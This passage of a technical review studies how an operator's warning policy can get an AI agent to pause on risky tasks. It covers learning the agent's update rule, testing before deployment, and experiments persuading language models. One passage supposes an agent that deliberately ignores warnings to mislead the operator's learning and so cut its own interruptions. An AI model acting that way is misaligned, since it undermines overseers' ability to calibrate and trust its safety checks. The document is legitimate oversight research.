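This is 40% for k = 1, 25% for k = 4 and 22% for k = 9. It stays above 20% for any finite k, so honest warnings work even on an agent with very lopsided goals. They fail only in the limit, where the agent doesn't mind the risk at all and the payoffs match the example in which nearly optimal choice left no guarantee.

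### Which belief errors fit these sets?

A belief error amounts to a wrong prior if one prior accounts for the agent's response to every message. To check this, divide the agent's final odds by the message's likelihood ratio, which gives the prior odds that a Bayesian would have needed to end up in the same place. Under Grether's rule, the result is

implied prior odds = (1/4)^γ × (likelihood ratio)^(β − 1).

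An agent that misuses the base rate but weighs evidence correctly (β = 1) behaves exactly like a Bayesian with the wrong prior, and this implied prior is the same for every likelihood ratio. At γ = 1.5, for instance, it is 0.11. When β is below 1, the implied prior falls as the evidence gets stronger. The agent that moves half as far as it should in log odds has an implied prior of 0.11 after a warning with a likelihood ratio of 4, and 0.06 after one with a ratio of 16. No single prior describes this agent, but an operator that never sends a warning stronger than the second can plan for a prior of 0.06.

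An updating error can also be treated as nearly optimal choice if it never lowers the agent's expected payoff by too much. If a belief is within ε of the Bayesian posterior, the resulting choice is within 2ε of the best. Putting η = 2ε into the guarantee for nearly optimal choice gives 0.2 / (0.5 + ε), the same rate as de Clippel and Zhang's method. The same conversion works for underreaction. The half-updating agent goes ahead at posteriors up to 0.8, where the mistake lowers its expected payoff by 0.6, and η = 0.6 gives a guarantee of 25%, which is what the operator gets by planning for that agent. With two states and two actions, the operator loses nothing by treating errors this way, as long as the agent reliably pauses once the evidence is strong enough. The operator still has to measure that threshold in every format the agent might read.

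Some agents never reach that point. One that moves only 30% of the way to the Bayesian posterior stops at 0.44 even after proof of the risk. No Bayesian would stop there, because proof moves any positive prior to 1 and leaves a prior of zero unchanged. This agent loses its whole payoff by going ahead, so the margin would have to be η = 1, which guarantees nothing. The same may be true of a model that discounts proof as something "someone said".

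With more than two states, even an agent that is easy to persuade may behave in a way that no wrong prior can explain. The agent that squares likelihoods paused after separate warnings about leaks and deletions, but went ahead when the operator merged them into one recommendation. For a Bayesian with any prior, the odds after the merged message are the average of the odds after the two separate ones, so if both warnings make it pause, the merged one must too. The range of nearly optimal choices does include this agent if η is at least 0.41, since it sometimes pauses when the risk is only 0.29. An operator that planned for that whole range would guarantee pauses on about 28% of tasks, but would not learn that separate warnings would have produced pauses on 68%.

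## Can the sender learn the update rule and adapt to it?

An operator that runs the same agent on thousands of tasks sees which warnings make it pause, and can infer from this how the agent updates. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the conservative receiver, which moves a fraction α of the way from its prior to the Bayesian posterior. α is fixed but unknown to the sender. In each round, the sender commits to a policy, sends a message under it, and sees the receiver's action. Regret here means the total over T rounds.

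No single warning can make the agent pause if α is below 0.375, so the operator has to search between 0.375 and 1. To test a guess m, the operator sets the false-alarm rate so that a warning raises the Bayesian posterior to 0.2 + 0.3/m, the level at which an agent with α = m starts to pause. It then waits for the next warning. If the agent pauses, α is at least m; otherwise, α is below m.

### Bold and cautious probes

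Binary search probes the middle of the remaining range, halving it each time. Locating α to within 1/T takes a number of probes proportional to log T, and the sender may lose an action on any of them. Pan and colleagues prove that binary search has regret of order log T.

They then improve on binary search by using the fact that a probe slightly above α loses the operator more than one slightly below it. Suppose α is 0.9. If the operator probes at m = 0.8, the agent pauses after the warning, and the operator loses only the few extra false alarms it could have sent, which comes to 0.08 of a pause by the time the probe ends. If the operator probes at m = 1, the agent ignores the warning, and the operator loses 0.94 of a pause. Similarly, a seller who posts a price slightly below what the buyer would pay loses the difference, while one who posts a price slightly above it loses the sale.

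Their second method, safe exploration, therefore approaches α from below. The operator starts at the lowest possible value and raises its guess in steps of 1/2 until the agent ignores a warning or the next step would leave the range. It then returns to the last guess that worked and squares the step size, so the steps shrink from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536. Each pass includes at most one ignored warning. Smaller steps require more probes, but each probe is closer to α and adds less regret, so the regret from each pass stays bounded. The number of passes grows only as log log T, so the total regret does too.

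With α = 0.9 and 10,000 tasks, the two searches compare as follows.

| To locate α within 1/10,000 | Binary search | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings used as probes | 13 | 112 |
| Warnings the agent ignores | 6 | 3 |
| Pauses lost compared with knowing α | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Risky tasks that go ahead, on average | 3.2 | 1.6 |

For a billion tasks, binary search would need 17 more probes, while safe exploration would add at most one ignored warning.

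No method can improve on log log T regret by more than a constant factor. In the proof, the sender faces a threshold drawn at random from a range. If it ever probes the bolder half of the remaining range, it has an even chance of losing the action. If it stays in the cautious half, it forgoes a little in every round. Either way, each stage adds at least a fixed amount to regret, and there are about log log T stages. The theorem establishes how fast regret grows but leaves its size uncertain. For the pause example, the paper's constants are about 0.007 for the lower bound and 9.5 for the upper bound.

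The same growth rate holds with more states and actions, but the sender can't be cautious from the beginning. If the agent might also abandon a task, for example, there may be no single warning that works for every possible α. The sender first has to narrow the range of α with probes chosen without regard to the immediate payoff. Pan and colleagues also let the prior and the payoffs change from round to round, as they would in a mixed queue of tasks. Under some regularity conditions, the same rate holds because α doesn't change.

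They leave noisy responses as an open problem, which is a serious gap when the receiver is a language model. Both searches treat every response as conclusive. Suppose α is 0.8 and the agent pauses once by chance after a probe at 0.875. Safe exploration never probes below 0.875 again, so it settles on warnings that the agent will normally ignore. The operator could repeat each probe and go by the majority response, but that would mean repeating the bold probes too.

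The agent can end up better or worse off when the sender learns α. Pan and colleagues give a three-action example in which a receiver with α = 0.2 does better when the sender knows α, and one with α = 1/3 does worse. The pause agent also does worse, since it makes no errors under honest warnings but pauses needlessly on 17.5% of tasks once the operator knows that α is 0.9.

### When α changes

Once the operator has learned that α is 0.9, it sends warnings with a posterior of 0.533, and the agent pauses on 37.5% of tasks. If an update then lowers α to 0.8, the agent needs a posterior of 0.575, so it ignores every warning and the pause rate falls to zero. To prevent this, the operator would have to cut its false-alarm rate only slightly, from 21.9% to 18.5%. If the update instead raised α to 1, the agent would still pause on 37.5% of tasks, and the operator would miss only the 2.5 percentage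 points it could gain by adjusting its warnings.

Safe exploration doesn't correct this, because it keeps the same policy for every round after the search. The operator can still watch the agent's responses. Warnings come on 37.5% of tasks, so if an agent that used to respond to every warning stops responding, the operator will see it ignore one after about three tasks on average. If the agent already ignored a few warnings at random, the operator needs to see several ignored in a row to be sure it has changed.

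The operator can also restart the search with each new version, which loses relatively few pauses. For 10,000 tasks per version and an α near 0.9, a restart takes about 300 tasks and loses about three pauses. Over ten versions, that is about 30 pauses out of 37,500, whereas honest warnings would have produced only 20,000 pauses in total.

But the count treats all pauses as equally valuable. The checker warns about every risky task whatever its false-alarm rate, so honest warnings already stop every risky task if α is at least 0.375. All the pauses that the operator gains by learning are therefore on safe tasks. During the search, the agent ignores a few warnings per version and goes ahead without pausing, and just over half of those warnings concern risky tasks. Ten restarts would let about 16 risky tasks go ahead without approval. An operator that values pauses only for the accidents they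 prevent shouldn't run this search on live tasks. The search makes sense for an operator that wants people to see more of the agent's work, or whose checker misses some risky tasks that false alarms would catch.

An operator can make a restart safer by using what it learned about the old version. If it is confident that an update moves α by at most 0.1, it can start at 0.8 instead of 0.375, which immediately gives a pause rate of 34.8%. *Meta-Learning for Repeated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) analyses this kind of reuse for a sender that faces a series of related persuasion tasks, each lasting m rounds. With full feedback, the sender's average regret per task approaches the order of √m times the standard deviation of the best policies across tasks. An operator therefore benefits more from reusing what it learned when successive versions are more similar.

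### Continuous drift

An agent may also change gradually, through frequent small fine-tunes or a growing memory. There seems to be no theorem yet on persuading a receiver whose update rule drifts. The closest analogue is *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Paes Leme, Sivan and colleagues, 2021), where a seller posts a price in each round and sees only whether the buyer accepts it. The buyer's value lies between 0 and 1 and can move by up to ε per round. The price corresponds to the guess m, and the buyer's value corresponds to α.

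Their seller keeps an interval that must contain the buyer's value and sets the price at its lower end, which the buyer always accepts. The interval widens every round because the value may have moved. After about 1/√ε rounds it is too wide, so the seller narrows it by binary search, which may lose a few sales. The average loss per round is of order √ε, up to logarithmic factors. No method does better against the worst-case drift, even if the seller knows ε. When the value moves randomly with no trend, the loss falls to order ε^(2/3).

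For ε = 0.0001, and ignoring constants, the seller has to search again about every hundred rounds and loses about 0.01 per round. An operator in the same position would keep having warnings ignored for as long as it used the agent. These estimates are too optimistic if the drift has no limit. *Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) restates a general result that total regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

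*Perishability of Data* (2017), another pricing paper, argues that gradual changes are harder to handle than abrupt ones, because the seller can detect an abrupt change and reset its estimate but may not notice a gradual one. For the pause agent, the direction of the change matters too. The operator notices if the agent becomes harder to persuade, because the pauses stop, but not if it becomes easier to persuade, because it goes on pausing as before. When Paes Leme and colleagues' seller doesn't know the rate of drift, it occasionally asks a high price to check whether the buyer will now pay more. An operator concerned with accidents can skip such checks, since all it misses is the chance to send more false alarms.

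### Learning a prior

Research on learning a Bayesian receiver's prior came before research on learning α. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (Li and Lin, 2025) describes a method that also uses the receiver's actions. To compare two states, the sender uses a message that it sends only in those states, and varies the ratio of how often it sends the message in each. The ratio at which the receiver switches actions reveals the ratio of its prior probabilities for the two states. If the pause agent switches at a false-alarm rate of 25%, its prior odds must be 0.25, so its prior is 0.2.

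The sender's regret is of order log T in general and log log T when the receiver has only two actions. With three actions, regret of order log T is unavoidable because the receiver may take the sender's preferred action only within a tiny range of beliefs, and the sender has to find that range.

The sender can't tell from a single switching point whether the receiver has an unusual prior or updates slowly. The agent with α = 0.9 and a Bayesian agent with a prior of 0.18 both stop pausing at a false-alarm rate of 21.9%. Pan and colleagues show that with two states and two actions, the sender doesn't need to distinguish these cases, because the best policy depends only on the switching point. They also show that with more states and actions, regret grows at least as fast as log T when both the prior and α are unknown. It is still an open question whether a method can match that rate.

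An estimate of the prior is never exact, so the sender needs a safety margin. Li and Lin add one through a step they call robustification, which they extend in *Learning to Design Information* (2025). The sender moves the belief behind each recommendation a small fraction δ of the way towards a belief at which the recommended action is clearly best. The beliefs then no longer average to the prior, so the sender occasionally discloses the state in full to restore that average. Finally, the sender replaces each disclosure with a recommendation of the action that is best in that state.

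In the pause example, δ = 0.01 moves the belief after a warning from 0.5 to 0.505. Since warnings came on 40% of tasks, the average belief would rise to 0.202, so on about 1% of occasions the checker instead reveals that the task is safe. The pause rate falls from 40% to 39.6%. In general the loss is at most

6ε / (p₀² D),

where ε is the total error in the estimated prior, p₀ is a lower limit on the probability of any state, and D is the margin by which each action beats the others at its most favourable belief. With p₀ = 0.2, D = 1 and ε = 0.001, the formula allows a loss of 15 points, although the δ it calls for is 0.01 and the actual loss is 0.4 points. The bound is useful only after the sender has learned the prior very precisely.

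Some senders have past records to learn from before they start. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), a prosecutor knows only that a court has convicted 40% of defendants. The judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If earlier prosecutors exaggerated as much as they could, half of the convicted were guilty and nobody else was, so the prior probability of guilt is 20%. If they held back as much as they could, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, so the prior is 70%. Planning for the 20% prior guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%, matching the record. The pause example has the same numbers, so an operator could read a log of past pauses in the same way, provided that the logged agents were Bayesian, knew the true rate of risk and had the same goals as the new agent. With two actions and more than two states, the method fails because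 no policy is guaranteed to match the recorded rate.

The sender learns more slowly when more about the receiver is unknown. In *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026), the receiver has an outside source of information that is fixed but hidden from the sender. For example, the receiver could be an agent that judges tasks correctly 60% of the time. This agent never pauses when the posterior induced by a warning is below 0.4, sometimes pauses from 0.4 up to 0.6, and always pauses from 0.6 upward. The sender has to find these jumps in how often the agent pauses and measure their size, which takes many repetitions at each posterior. Vurankaya and Topcu's method has regret of order T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 tasks that is 1,000, compared with single figures for log T or log log T, though the constants also differ.

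The receiver may also notice that the sender is learning. If the pause agent wanted fewer false alarms, it could ignore every warning that was not certain to be right. The operator would conclude that α was 0.375 and change to honest warnings. *Learning to Design Information*, by Li and Lin, counters such deception by recording one response and then keeping the policy unchanged for m more rounds. If the receiver values each round at a fraction γ of the one before, it can gain at most γ^(m+1) / (1 − γ) by misleading the sender. With γ = 0.9 and m = 50 that is about 0.05, so the receiver would mislead the sender only when it would lose almost nothing by doing so. The delays raise regret to order log² T. If the receiver cares about the future as much as the present, no method can make the average loss approach zero. A model that treats each task as a separate problem has no reason to deceive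 in this way, but one that plans across tasks might.

### Receivers that learn from payoffs

The operator could leave the learning to the agent. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) studies a receiver that knows neither the prior nor the sender's policy and doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It learns how to respond to each message from how well its past actions turned out. The sender doesn't commit to a policy and may change it every round.

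Lin and Chen assume only that the receiver has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average payoff ends up at least about as high as if it had used the best fixed response to each message. Using one policy throughout, the sender can then get at least U\* minus a term of order √(Reg(T)/T), where U\* is the classical value and Reg(T) is the receiver's total regret. That policy needs a margin, because the 25% policy leaves the pause agent indifferent after a warning, and an agent that never paused would therefore have no regret.

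Suppose the agent gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error, and its total regret over 10,000 tasks is at most 100. With a posterior of 0.6, the operator sends about 3,333 warnings, and the agent loses 0.2 on average for each one it ignores. It can therefore ignore at most 500 of them, so it pauses on at least about 28% of tasks. The operator needs to know how much regret the agent can have, but not α or any other feature of its updating.

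A sender that changes its policy might do better than the classical value by exploiting the time the receiver takes to learn. Lin suggests a sender that is honest at first and then always makes the same recommendation. If the operator warns honestly for 3,000 tasks, the agent sees 600 warnings, all correct. The operator then warns about every task. An agent that chooses whichever action has had the best results after a warning keeps pausing for about 1,000 more tasks, until the false alarms have cancelled out the 600 earlier successes. By then it has paused on 1,600 of 4,000 tasks, or exactly 40%.

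In this example, the sender can't get a no-regret agent to pause on much more than 40% of tasks. Such an agent does at least about as well as if it had never paused, so its needless pauses can't noticeably outnumber its useful ones, and pausing is useful only on the 20% of tasks that are risky. Lin and Chen construct another persuasion problem in which the sender gets clearly more than U\* from some no-regret learners. They also identify a stronger condition, no swap regret, that rules this out. A receiver has no swap regret if it could not have gained by replacing one action with another wherever it took the first, for example by going ahead every time it had paused. Against a receiver with total swap regret SReg(T), the sender gets at most U\* plus a term of order SReg(T)/T, even if the sender knows the receiver's algorithm.

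A deployed model with frozen weights usually isn't a learner in this sense. If it starts every task with an empty context, its response to a given warning doesn't change over time, apart from randomness. An agent that ignores honest warnings will keep ignoring them, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

The same model could count as a learner if its context held a record of past warnings, its own actions and what each task turned out to be, including tasks on which it paused, and if its responses improved with that record. Its memory would have to keep growing, because an agent that remembers only its last few hundred tasks may stop improving after that. The coin experiments give reason to doubt that the model would use the record properly, since Qwen3-235B often ignored the new tosses. Retraining on logged outcomes could also produce a learner, consisting of the model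 and its training process. The guarantee would then hold only if training rewarded the same payoffs that the operator assumed.

### Testing before deployment

A probe can teach the operator something about α only if some of the agents the operator considers possible would ignore the warning, so learning from actions carries a risk of failure. A sender that wants to learn only the rate of risky tasks can avoid this risk. In *Learning to Persuade on the Fly* (Zu, Iyer and Xu, 2021), the sender estimates that rate from the tasks and sends only recommendations that would persuade the receiver under every rate still plausible. With high probability none of them fails, but regret rises to about √T, and no method that is persuasive in this sense can improve on that by more than logarithmic factors. This approach can't find α, because the outcomes of tasks give no information about how the agent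 updates.

But the operator can move its probes to artificial tasks, where an ignored warning does no harm. Bold probes then use only computing time, and binary search is the better method because it needs fewer of them. The operator can repeat each probe to average out noise. After choosing a policy, the operator can send the same kind of warning many times and count how often the agent fails to pause. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. With n = 3,000 and p = 0.001, this is about 5%, so a run with no failures shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%.

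At α = 0.9, the operator sends about 3,750 warnings per 10,000 tasks. A failure rate of 0.1% would still mean about four ignored warnings, roughly as many as safe exploration causes on live tasks. The operator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the bound to 0.01%.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 100 rewordings of each of 30 tasks, and the agent responds to all rewordings of a task alike, they count as only 30 trials, and the bound is nearly 10%. The operator also needs fresh trials for the policy it chooses. If it tries ten policies on 3,000 trials each and keeps one that had no failures, without testing it again, the bound rises from about 0.1% to about 0.18%.

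The bound applies only to the version tested and to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. The 3,000 trials with the α = 0.9 agent do not bound the failure rate of its successor with α = 0.8, which would fail on the first trial. If a new version ignored only 1% of warnings, the operator would need about 300 new trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

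## What happened when information design was tried on language models?

An operator's warnings reach its agent as text, so the operator also has to describe the policy behind them in words. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model will act on a policy that the sender simply describes in its message.

In one scenario, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming. It has an 80% chance of working for him, in which case he would gain 1. Otherwise he would lose 5. His expected payoff is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so without further information he should refuse. Alice tells him that she recommends the method whenever it would work and 30% of the time when it wouldn't. If Bob believes her, a recommendation raises his belief that it would work to 0.8 / 0.86, or 93%, and his expected payoff to 0.58, so he should accept.

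Eight models served as senders and five as receivers, with 100 scenarios per pairing. The receiver's prompt either explained Bayesian persuasion and asked for a calculation, or only asked for a decision. The sender described its policy with explicit calculations or in plain words, except in two baselines, where it made an ordinary appeal or used other persuasion strategies. An attempt succeeded if the receiver accepted.

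When the receivers knew their payoffs, they accepted 82% of the time after messages with calculations, 77% after plain-worded policies and about 60% in the baselines. When they had to work out their payoffs from the story, they accepted 82% of the time after messages with calculations, 92% after plain-worded policies and about 80% in the baselines.

However, the receiver was probably persuaded by something other than information. The published prompts give the sender, Alice, the odds and the payoffs but don't tell her the actual state, so her recommendation seems to carry no information about it. If so, a Bayesian who knew this would ignore her, just as they would ignore a checker that warns about every task.

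He and colleagues also removed parts of the messages that DeepSeek-V3.1 sent. Removing the description of the policy lowered acceptance only from 98% to 95% for messages with calculations, and from 83% to 78% for those in plain words. In the theory, a message can change beliefs only because of the policy. Removing the calculated belief and payoffs lowered acceptance more, from 98% to 88%.

Telling receivers that knew about Bayesian persuasion to be very rational and calculate carefully raised their acceptance rate from 89% to 97%. They apparently checked the arithmetic but not whether Alice, the sender, was telling the truth about her policy. This helps an operator whose stated false-alarm rate is true, but an agent this trusting would believe a false rate just as readily.

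In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) avoid the question of trust by writing the policy into the receiver's prompt. They turn three standard problems (recommendation letters, a courtroom and law enforcement) into games between two language models. The state is a text, such as a description of a student's background, and the message in that game is the recommendation letter. Each side's strategy is a short prompt to its model. The sender's prompt, for example, might set how much detail the letter gives.

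The solver built by Li, Lin and colleagues starts with a few prompts for each side, plays them against each other and computes an equilibrium of the resulting payoff table. It then looks for prompts that would do better against that equilibrium, adds them and repeats until neither side can improve. They report that this reproduces the classic results and finds effective policies in games with several stages. But the solver optimizes the receiver's prompt along with the sender's. An operator usually has to persuade an agent as it is, and that agent may not respond like one whose prompt was tuned for the game.

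### Verdicts under assigned rules

A sender could plan around a non-Bayesian receiver if a prompt alone could fix the receiver's update rule. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tests this in a game between a prosecutor and a court, built from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Gemini-2.5-Pro split each trial into pieces of evidence and rated their strength. Another model, playing the court, started from a 0.5 probability of guilt, read the evidence in three instalments and gave a belief and a verdict after each. The evidence most favourable to the prosecution came either first or last.

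Courts convicted more often when the strongest evidence came first, even when the prompt told them to use Bayes' rule. Part of this gap is legitimate, because courts shown the evidence in different orders have read different evidence after the first instalment. By the end they have all read the same evidence, so a Bayesian's verdict would no longer depend on the order.

The table gives conviction rates after the first instalment, with the strongest evidence first, under three assigned rules.

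| Court | Bayes' rule | Moves halfway from the prior | Squares the likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 26% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 37% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56% | 7% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 98% | 94% |

The models changed their verdicts in the direction one would expect from a cautious or an excitable judge, but neither of the non-Bayesian rules should have changed any verdict. The court's payoffs treat both errors as equally bad, so it should convict at any belief above 0.5. A court that starts at 0.5 and moves half as far as Bayes' rule requires ends up on the same side of 0.5 as a Bayesian court, and so does one that squares the likelihoods.

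GPT-OSS-120B behaved roughly in this way. The prompts did not set a threshold for convicting, and the other three models probably required much more than even odds, as real courts do. A court that convicts only above 0.8, for example, will acquit everyone if it updates its belief only halfway, because its belief can't exceed 0.75. The sample sizes appear to differ between the rules, so small gaps mean little, but the fall from 87% to 26% is large. An operator that assigned its agent an update rule without setting a threshold could get similarly unexpected results.

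### Wording as part of the design

In all of these trials, the wording around the evidence could matter as much as the evidence. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds this wording to the theory. The sender first chooses a framing, a text that does not depend on the state, which sets the receiver's prior. The sender also commits to a signaling policy, and after seeing a message, the receiver updates that prior by Bayes' rule.

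The operator of the pause agent might have several accurate ways to describe the task queue, each leaving the agent with a different prior p. For any known prior below 0.5, the best false-alarm rate is p / (1 − p). The agent then pauses on 40% of tasks if its prior is 0.2 and on 54% if its prior is 0.3. At 0.5 it pauses on every task, even without warnings. The true rate of risk is still 0.2, so all the extra pauses are on safe tasks.

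When the policy is fixed and the sender can choose only the wording, one prior has to suit every message, and a prior that makes one message persuasive may make another less persuasive. Dütting and colleagues prove that finding the best prior is NP-hard, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a payoff arbitrarily close to the best one unless P = NP. This holds even if the sender knows exactly what prior each text produces and can produce any prior. The difficulty comes from having many states, actions and messages. With a short list of candidate texts, the sender can try each one.

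Under a fixed policy, small errors in predicting a text's effect can also hurt the sender, as with the agent whose prior was 0.19 instead of 0.2.

Choosing wording and policy together is easier, because the sender can fit the policy to the prior and needs only one message per action. For a finite list of texts, it solves a standard linear program for each text and keeps the best result. If the wording can produce any prior and the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the state, there is an efficient exact method. If the wording can produce only some convex set of priors, Dütting and colleagues give a method whose running time grows roughly as

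(number of states)^(log(number of actions) / ε²),

which is somewhat slower than polynomial. It matches the best possible payoff, but only for a receiver that will follow advice that is up to ε worse than its best option. They leave open whether the exact problem is hard.

The sender's payoff under the best joint design also changes smoothly with the prior, so the sender loses little by allowing for a small error in its estimate of a text's effect. If the operator expects a description to leave the agent with a prior of 0.3 but knows it could be 0.29, it can plan for 0.29 and get pauses on 52.7% of tasks instead of 54.3%.

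These results assume that some model can predict the receiver's prior from any text with an error of at most ε. Dütting and colleagues suggest that if the receiver is itself a language model, the sender can just ask for its prior and get an "essentially exact" answer. This is optimistic because a model's stated probabilities do not always capture what drives its choices, and asking for them can change its behavior. The theory also assumes that wording affects only the prior. The "someone said" discount violates this assumption because the wording changed how much models updated on the same evidence.

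Their experiment tests the mapping on human customers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 read a real clothing brand's slogan and product description, then estimated the probability that style-conscious buyers would assign to each product type (chic or functional, durable or not). Separately, 55 people compared the types in pairs. GPT-5.2's estimates were very close to the beliefs inferred from people's answers, and Claude's at least ranked the types in the same order.

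The two models then rewrote the text repeatedly, guided by GPT-5.2's estimate of the resulting prior, the computed payoff and an accuracy score. Both improved on the original text, and Claude improved on it more. But nobody in the experiment received a signal and acted on it. The payoffs come from a linear program that assumes buyers apply Bayes' rule to the brand's discounts, so the experiment is evidence about only the first half of the theoretical model.

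### Arguments against a correct answer

An agent usually gets information from sources other than its operator, and those sources may argue for something false. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) measures how nine models respond to three turns of argument on MMLU-Pro exam questions and a set of safety questions. GPT-4o initially answered 56% of the exam questions correctly. After three turns of misleading argument, it had given up 51% of its correct answers, and its accuracy had fallen to 27%. When the argument was for the right answer, it corrected 85% of its mistakes and reached 94% accuracy. GPT-4o could evidently tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, but not nearly well enough to resist the bad ones.

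Newer models may do better. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which larger models and those that reason before answering were harder to persuade. He et al. likewise found that their smallest receivers accepted almost anything.

Persuaders also improve with training. In the Old Bailey game, the researchers trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as prosecutors, rewarding them for raising the court's belief in guilt whether or not the defendant was guilty. After only 100 training steps against a varied set of courts, the models raised that belief by an average of 0.44 to 0.46, out of a possible 0.5. GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model that was not trained for the game, averaged 0.41. The court in this comparison was also GPT-5-mini, so the small trained models were better at persuading GPT-5-mini than another instance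 of it was.

This weakens the most dependable guarantee in the pause example. Honest warnings secure a pause rate of 20% whatever else the agent learns, but only if it interprets its other sources as a Bayesian would. Suppose every risky task comes with text arguing that it is safe, and the agent gives up its correct belief as often as GPT-4o did. The pause rate then falls to about 10%, and half of the risky tasks go ahead without approval. The size of this fall is only illustrative, because exam questions are a rough stand-in for judgments of risk and GPT-4o is an old model. The operator could not prevent the fall by changing its warning policy, because the warnings are already as strong as they can be.

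### The least favourable receiver

No policy in these trials was chosen for its worst-case performance. But He et al. publish the result for every combination of receiver and prompt, so readers can find the worst one. The table shows the worst-case results with DeepSeek-V3.1 as sender, across five receivers with two prompts each.

| Type of message | Payoffs stated: average | Payoffs stated: lowest of ten | Payoffs not stated: average | Payoffs not stated: lowest of ten |
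|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary appeal | 58% | 4% | 84% | 60% |
| Other strategies | 56% | 3% | 86% | 56% |
| Policy in plain words | 83% | 23% | 96% | 87% |
| Policy with calculations | 98% | 92% | 87% | 55% |

When payoffs are stated, the plain-worded policy seems to do reasonably well on average, but a receiver that was another copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted it only 23% of the time when its prompt did not explain Bayesian persuasion. With the explanation, it accepted 93% of the time. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern, accepting 87% of the time without the explanation and 60% with it. The more difficult prompt therefore differs between models, so a sender can't test them all with just one.

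The best choice also depends on whether receivers know their payoffs. A sender that isn't sure whether they do would get the best worst-case result from calculations, whose lowest rate is 55%, compared with 23% for plain words. But 55% is only the lowest rate among the ten receivers tested, and another receiver could fall below it.

No trial compares a receiver with a later version of the same model. He et al. include a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B among their receivers but not the original, so we can't tell from their data how fine-tuning changed it.

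Cheng and You ran the only real test of whether a sender transfers to unfamiliar models. In their evaluation, senders argue for 475 claims on contested topics over one or three rounds, and the receiver states its position on a seven-point scale before and after. The receiver sees no signaling policy, so its shift can't be compared with a Bayesian posterior. They trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, against Llama-3.1-8B alone, then tried it on two other models. The table gives average shifts in points, with DeepSeek-R1 for comparison.

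| Receiver | DeepSeek-R1, one round | DeepSeek-R1, three rounds | Small sender before training, three rounds | After training, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The training carried over unevenly. It added 0.33 points against Mistral, which the sender hadn't encountered before, but only 0.06 against Qwen. In a single round, the choice of receiver mattered far more than the choice of sender. The seven senders that Cheng and You tested moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.01 to 0.23 points, while DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama by 0.23 points and Mistral by 1.48. The ranking of receivers also changed with the number of rounds, as Llama was harder to move than Qwen in one round but easier in three.

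The Old Bailey game tests transfer to unfamiliar update rules. The researchers estimated the parameters of Grether's rule from the verdicts of 446 real court sessions and had GPT-5-mini judge using those estimates. Against these courts, two of the three prosecutor models did better when trained against a mixture of rules than when trained only against Bayesian courts. With the mixture, the average effect rose from 0.26 to 0.44 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.20 to 0.34 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but fell slightly for Mistral-7B, from 0.42 to 0.39. Training against several rules resembles robust persuasion, but it maximized the average result over the mixture rather than the result against the hardest rule. GPT-5-mini also played the court during training, so the game did not test transfer to a different court model.

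Testing against a single kind of receiver can also mislead in the other direction, by making a model look harmless when it isn't. In a separate game, where one model tries to get money out of another, Claude Sonnet 4 had little success with receivers told to follow Bayes' rule but a lot with receivers told to follow other rules.

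## Can the AI be made to update predictably instead?

So far the operator has had to discover the agent's update rule or guard against it, but it might instead be able to fix the rule in advance. It might do this by choosing whether the agent reasons before acting or what tools the agent has, or perhaps by training the agent or putting the operator's own program between the agent's belief and the pause. Any known rule would do, but most researchers have aimed for Bayes' rule.

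### Reasoning and code

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) first checks whether the probabilities that models state are consistent with one another. If someone gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, a bookmaker can sell them a ticket on each for 1.10 in total. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so they lose 0.10 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever stated probabilities break the axioms of probability.

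Three models answered 30 sets of related forecasting questions. When each question came in a separate chat, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and axiom. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of the Donbas by a certain date, and an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. When the questions came in a single chat, violations fell to 10% of the sets for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The separate-chat figures probably overstate the incoherence, because the test counts any difference as a violation and the models' answers vary at random between chats. But an operator whose agent starts every task in a new chat also faces that random variation.

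Filbry and colleagues then compared models' beliefs with Bayesian ones in two games. In Twenty Questions, the model must identify an animal. The Bayesian reference comes from the model's own judgments about single animals and questions, so the game tests only whether the model is consistent with itself. In ProteinWorld, the model must identify one of eight invented proteins from laboratory measurements. The prompt gives the prior and every relevant probability distribution, so there is one correct posterior after each measurement.

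Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the right answer a probability more than 30 points lower than a Bayesian player did in both games. Models from 2026 often picked the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability, while the weaker, older models did no better than guessing.

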